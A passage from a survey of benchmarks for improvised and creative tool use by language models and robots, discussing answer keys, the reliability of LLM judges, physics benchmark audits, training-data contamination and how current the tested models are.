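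The gold answer could be risky. For example, the database includes cutting with a broken lens from a pair of glasses. The uniqueness check should remove any scene with a better option, but a sensible person might still prefer to leave a parcel unopened rather than cut it open with the lens. A model that did so would be marked wrong. The team suggests that future benchmarks could test whether models foresee consequences and reject risky uses.

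A good item would include a dangerous solution that looks better than the safe one. For example, someone wants to stay warm overnight in a small tent and has a glowing charcoal grill, a pan of hot water, a metal bottle and a thick sock. The grill would give off the most heat, but its carbon monoxide could kill the person. Pouring the water into the bottle and putting it in the sock would be much safer. The problem shouldn't mention fumes, so as to test whether the model identifies the danger without a hint. Raters could score warmth and danger separately, and note whether the model warned about the grill.

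### Credit for several valid answers

MacGyver and the physical tests can accept any workable solution, but the two benchmarks that examine parts most closely accept just one answer.

Qian and colleagues describe success on MM-CreativityBench as finding a physically valid and appropriate combination of object and part. Many answers could fit that description, but their main score counts only the gold combination. In their small study with MacGyver problems, however, they told the LLM judge that a solution could be strong even if it differed from the reference.

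The pipe problem shows how easily a designer can miss a solution. Someone could stick the gum under the magnet and lower both on a long strip of tape, instead of joining the rod and the ruler. The magnet can't attract the ring, but it is heavy enough to press the gum against the ring. A benchmark with a single gold answer would count this as choosing a distractor.

A better answer key would start with solutions proposed by many people and models. Researchers could build the pipe cheaply, test each solution and add those that work to the key. They could also give partial credit for solutions that work only sometimes.

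A language model could suggest candidates for the accepted answers. In *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), a model lists four or five unusual tools for each task, such as a coin in place of a screwdriver. The instructions specify objects that "might work but are less ideal", so someone would still have to test them before accepting them.

### Settings beyond the household

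CreativityBench and MM-CreativityBench use only household scenes. MacGyver and PhysTool-Bench cover a wider range of settings, including caves, farms, workshops and clinics. BuildArena and BesiegeField involve engineering.

These benchmarks barely cover improvisation that depends on specialist knowledge. MacGyver's raters judge solutions as ordinary readers, and they may not know enough to judge a problem about aphids or engines. PhysTool-Bench requires specialist knowledge, but it favors professional methods over the workarounds a mechanic or nurse might need when the proper equipment is missing.

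One suitable item would describe a nurse in a remote clinic who has a bag of intravenous fluid but no stand. Without a pump, the fluid flows properly only if the bag hangs well above the patient's arm. The available objects might be a camera tripod, a low stool, a bucket and some cord. Tying the bag to the top of the extended tripod would work, but the stool wouldn't raise it enough. Nurses should write and rate such items, because other people may not know how high the bag has to be or what else could go wrong. Nurses and people without medical training should both take the test, since the difference between their scores would show how much the item depends on specialist knowledge.

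### Testing solutions by trying them out

More benchmarks now test solutions by carrying them out. Gao and colleagues test newly designed tools in simulation, and Akbulut and colleagues test existing objects on real robots. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a human-shaped robot has to choose a suitable tool over decoys, pick it up and use it. Some tasks also require the robot to move around as it does this. The benchmark has 18 tasks and includes 3,100 human demonstrations for training. It compares seven control programs in simulation and three on a real robot.

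*HumanoidToolBench* also records when the robot touches a candidate tool, lifts the suitable one and applies it to the target. These records help to distinguish a bad choice from a clumsy movement. Unlike a record of final successes, they also show when a robot reaches for the wrong tool before changing its choice.

In BesiegeField, every machine follows a fixed control routine, so differences in scores mainly reflect how well the model designed the machine. The main benchmark leaves out picking up objects because success would depend on both the machine and its control strategy.

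The same approach could work for household objects. Suppose a key has slid far under a fridge, where the gap is two centimetres high. The model has to choose a wire coat hanger, a rolled-up magazine, a belt or a wooden spoon, then specify which part of it to use and the angle at which to hold it. A fixed program then sweeps the object under the fridge in a simulator. The hanger's hook can catch the key if the hanger is held flat, but it won't fit under the fridge if the hanger is upright. A written answer that just said "use the hook" wouldn't show which way the model would hold the hanger.

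Researchers should also run the control program with a part and angle chosen by a person who has retrieved a key this way, much as Zhou and colleagues had people specify the working part for their robot. If the hanger still often missed the key, the researchers would need to improve the program before blaming the model's choice.

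## How far the scores can be trusted

Few of these benchmarks test solutions by carrying them out, so most scores depend on an answer key or a judge's opinion, and either can be wrong. A score can also be too high because the questions were in the model's training data. Even an accurate score may be for a model that its developer has since replaced.

### How well LLM judges recognise creativity

Researchers use LLM judges mainly because there are too many answers for people to read. The ten models in *CreativityBench* gave nearly 120,000 answers that didn't match the gold answer.

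In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can tell creative solutions from ordinary ones. They took 573 unconventional solutions from MacGyver and had language models write conventional problems and solutions involving similar tools. They then rephrased both sets in the same style. Infeasible solutions had already been filtered out, so the test covered only whether a judge can recognise novelty.

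The researchers compared the judge with three automatic measures of the text. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear in a large collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are according to a language model. The third measure checks for common grammatical patterns, on the theory that creative writing uses them less.

| Measure | Unconventional solutions | Conventional solutions | Supposed sign of creativity |
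|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.76 | 0.75 | Higher |
| Perplexity | 13.98 | 14.11 | Higher |
| Share with a common grammatical pattern | 38.7% | 31.9% | Lower |
| LLM judge (1 to 5) | 3.02 | 2.60 | Higher |

The three automatic measures failed to separate the two sets correctly. The Creativity Index barely differed between them, and the other two measures ranked them in the wrong order. This is unsurprising, because "tape the chopsticks to the tongs" is an inventive plan in ordinary words, and the rephrasing had removed most differences in style. Lu and colleagues also extracted five core concepts from each solution and measured how far apart their meanings were. Both sets averaged 0.402 on 30 solutions of each kind.

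The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better, but its scores for the two sets overlapped heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, a random unconventional solution would outscore a random conventional one only about 62% of the time. When human annotators picked the more creative of two examples, they matched the labels 73% of the time across this dataset and two others on story plots and research papers.

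The judge was also inconsistent. It assessed 20 of the problem-solving cases three times each and gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of them, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips between two labels. More than half of the consistent verdicts were wrong. Asking whether a solution was unconventional, instead of whether it was conventional, produced contradictory verdicts in about 20% of evaluations. The paper is unclear about the direction of the judge's bias, since the text reports too many "unconventional" verdicts and a figure caption reports the opposite.

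Random inconsistency matters less when a study averages over many answers. If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.09. That is still about as large as the improvement in feasibility in the preliminary study for *CreativityBench*, from 3.44 to 3.52. Averaging doesn't reduce bias. A judge that gave higher scores to longer explanations would favor a wordy model however many answers it graded.

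How researchers use a judge's scores also matters. For story plots, Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of 300 plots passed, so the judge's accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing. But the judge gave plots by people an average score of 2.69 and plots by language models 2.02. By the same calculation as before, it would score a human plot above a model's about three quarters of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from the cut-off, and judges may be better at comparing answers than at deciding whether one is creative enough.

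The evidence on feasibility is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues' judge usually agreed with human raters on MacGyver solutions, although nobody tried the solutions out. Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini as judges. All the judges they tested are old by now, and newer ones may be more reliable. Until someone shows that they are, an LLM judge's creativity scores are weak evidence, particularly for small differences.

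### When the answer key is wrong

A fixed answer key makes judging consistent, but the key may contain mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. One consisted of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

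This is textbook-style physics, with definite answers that a solver can usually calculate. In one question from another of the benchmarks, the solver must find the tension in a rope tied around three balls. A model could answer all such questions correctly and still not suggest using the rubber pads on a shower rod. The study is relevant to tool use because of its findings about scoring.

The reviewers examined the 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They found that 86 were faulty or had a faulty reference answer, and that the grader had rejected a correct answer to another four. The other eight were real mistakes by the model. The team dropped those 86, which left 116 of the original 202 questions.

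The rise in the score comes almost entirely from dropping those questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 78.7% on 116 is about 91. Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but the reviewers didn't check the questions that the model had passed, some of which may also be faulty. An audit that looks only at failures will nearly always raise the score. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Across the four benchmarks reviewed this way, two reviewers looked at 196 of the questions and disagreed on 29%. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

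The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method and nearly the same set of questions.

Some of the other benchmarks had poor grading programs. On PHYBench, the program gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. On PRISM-Physics, reviewers examined 74 rejected answers and attributed 48 rejections to the grader, 26 to faulty questions and none to mistakes by the model.

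Tool-use papers describe narrower checks than the physics audit, in which experts re-graded what the model had written. Annotators reviewed the questions in PIQA and MM-CreativityBench before release, which can catch unclear wording but may miss a good answer that nobody has thought of yet. Ma and colleagues read 100 of Gemini's failures on PhysTool-Bench to see which required tools it had missed, but this assumes that the list of required tools is right. The human study of CreativityBench asked people about the gold answers, not the models' answers.

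A simple calculation gives an idea of how much faulty keys could matter. If a model gets no credit on faulty questions, then

measured score = score on sound questions × share of questions that are sound

For Humanity's Last Exam, this gives 78.7% × 116/202 = 45%, close to the original 47.3%. The share of sound questions in the tool-use benchmarks is unknown. If a third of the tasks in MM-CreativityBench had faulty keys, the best untrained model's 24% would correspond to 36% on the sound ones. Faulty keys could therefore make a large difference, but about 70% of the tasks would have to be faulty for the model's true score to be 80%.

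An audit of tool use would also be harder in that checking an answer may require a physical test. A physicist can show on paper that two formulas are equal, but someone may have to try both a folded towel and a rubber pad on a painted wall to find out whether the towel protects the paint as well.

### Evidence that models saw the questions

Contamination, unlike a faulty key, usually makes scores too high. The most direct way to detect it is to search the training text, which outside researchers can rarely do. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, had access to the text behind two families of models. Their method has four steps:

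1. Search the training text for sequences of at least eight tokens that also appear in a test question.
2. Give each question a contamination score based on how much of it turns up.
3. Count the question as contaminated if its score is above a threshold.
4. Subtract the model's score on the uncontaminated questions from its score on the whole test. The result is the estimated gain from contamination.

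On PIQA, the estimated gain for the largest Llama 1 model was at least 10 points. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar analysis that flagged 55% of PIQA and estimated gains of 7.9 to 8.5 points for three model sizes. With 55% flagged, a gain of 8 points means the models scored about 15 points higher on flagged questions than on the others.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of contamination, because flagged questions could be easier for other reasons. When PIQA scores depend on the probability of each solution, a common phrase in the correct solution can raise its probability even if the model has never seen the question. The phrase also makes the question more likely to be flagged, because the search includes the correct solution. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves and have some preliminary evidence for it. A web page about removing strawberry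 stems with a straw could also cause a question to be flagged, although reading such a page is an ordinary way to learn the trick.

Another method works without access to the training text. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave base models several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. If a model then writes out other questions from the same test, with their options and correct answers, those questions were almost certainly in its training data. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense.

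None of the four models reproduced a complete PIQA question, but each wrote out the goal without both solutions for 0.9% to 4.7% of the 1,838 questions. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since many goals are short descriptions of common household jobs. ERNIE had the fewest matches, although it had by far the most leaked questions across the other tests. Qin and colleagues caution that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean, because a model may have seen a question without reproducing it in this test.

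The four models scored between 93.3% and 96.2% on PIQA, about the same as the human score of 94.9%. Even if every question with a matching goal counted as wrong, they would score between 89.2% and 95.4%. The leaks found by this method therefore can't explain most of their success, but the original PIQA is no longer very useful for comparing strong models.

Researchers can also change familiar questions slightly and see whether scores fall. Qin and colleagues did this with 89 programming tasks, using modified versions from the MaxxBench benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the modified tasks were harder, so a fair test needs changes that keep the difficulty about the same. Jiang and colleagues' altered objects in Affordance20Q are a similar check for tool use, but with only 30 games.

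PROST, MacGyver and EscapeBench are also public, but that only makes contamination possible.

### Which models the scores describe

The table lists the newest models in the main published results for each benchmark. Other teams may have tested newer ones since.

| Benchmark | Newest models in the main results | Year of models |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 2026 |
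| PROST, full version | Llama-3-8B | 2024 |
| NEWTON, original tracks | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| MacGyver, human ratings | GPT-4, Claude 2 | 2023 |
| MacGyver, LLM judges | Qwen3, GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 |
| EscapeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Unlikely substitutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Affordance20Q | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 |
| CreativityBench | GPT-5.2 | 2025 |
| MM-CreativityBench | GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 | 2026 |
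| PhysToolBench | GPT-5 | 2025 |
| PhysTool-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 |
| ToolDex | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 |
| Robot substitutes | GPT-5.2 | 2025 |

The table contains no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The closest result is GPT-6 Astra's score on ToolDex, but ToolDex mostly tests choosing and locating tools in a picture.

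Papers tend to describe the models they test as "current", which soon stops being true. *CreativityBench* concludes that creative tool use "remains a major challenge for current models", but the newest model it tested was from 2025. People did better overall than GPT-4 and its contemporaries on MacGyver, and much better than models from 2025 on PhysToolBench. We can't tell from these results whether people are still ahead. We also can't assume that newer models have caught up, because progress on other tests may not carry over to improvising.

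Claims about model size have the same limitation. *CreativityBench* found that, within a model family, increasing size soon brought little improvement. The models compared were from about the same time and had similar training, so the result gives little evidence about whether a new generation with different training would do better.

Successes remain informative for longer than failures, because newer models may succeed where older ones failed. GPT-4o's choice of a swimming cap to carry water shows that a language model could make this kind of substitution in 2024, whatever later models do. Flaws in the tests also remain when newer models take them. EscapeBench's scripts will still reject workable ideas, and NEWTON's human figure will still measure agreement between annotators.

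### Checking a new score

Suppose a developer announces that a new model scores 30% on MM-CreativityBench, six points more than Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would score about 2%, so the model clearly beats chance. But the benchmark has no human score, so the result doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than people.

The six-point lead could still be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such scores is 6.7 points. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise.

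It's also worth finding out how many of the rejected answers would have worked. The developer could pick 50 of them at random and have people judge them without knowing the gold answers. If 15 of the 50 were workable, the model's estimated success rate would be

30% + 70% × 15/50 = 51%

This estimate could easily be off by nine points because the sample is only 50. People should also check some of the accepted answers, because a model can name the right part but explain its use badly, as the trained model did with the lid of the storage bin.

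The grader on this benchmark is a program that compares names, so it gives the same result every time. If an LLM judge graded the answers instead, the developer should report how often the judge agreed with people on similar answers and with itself when regrading the same answer. Readers should also check whether the judge saw the gold answer, or an argument for it, before grading.
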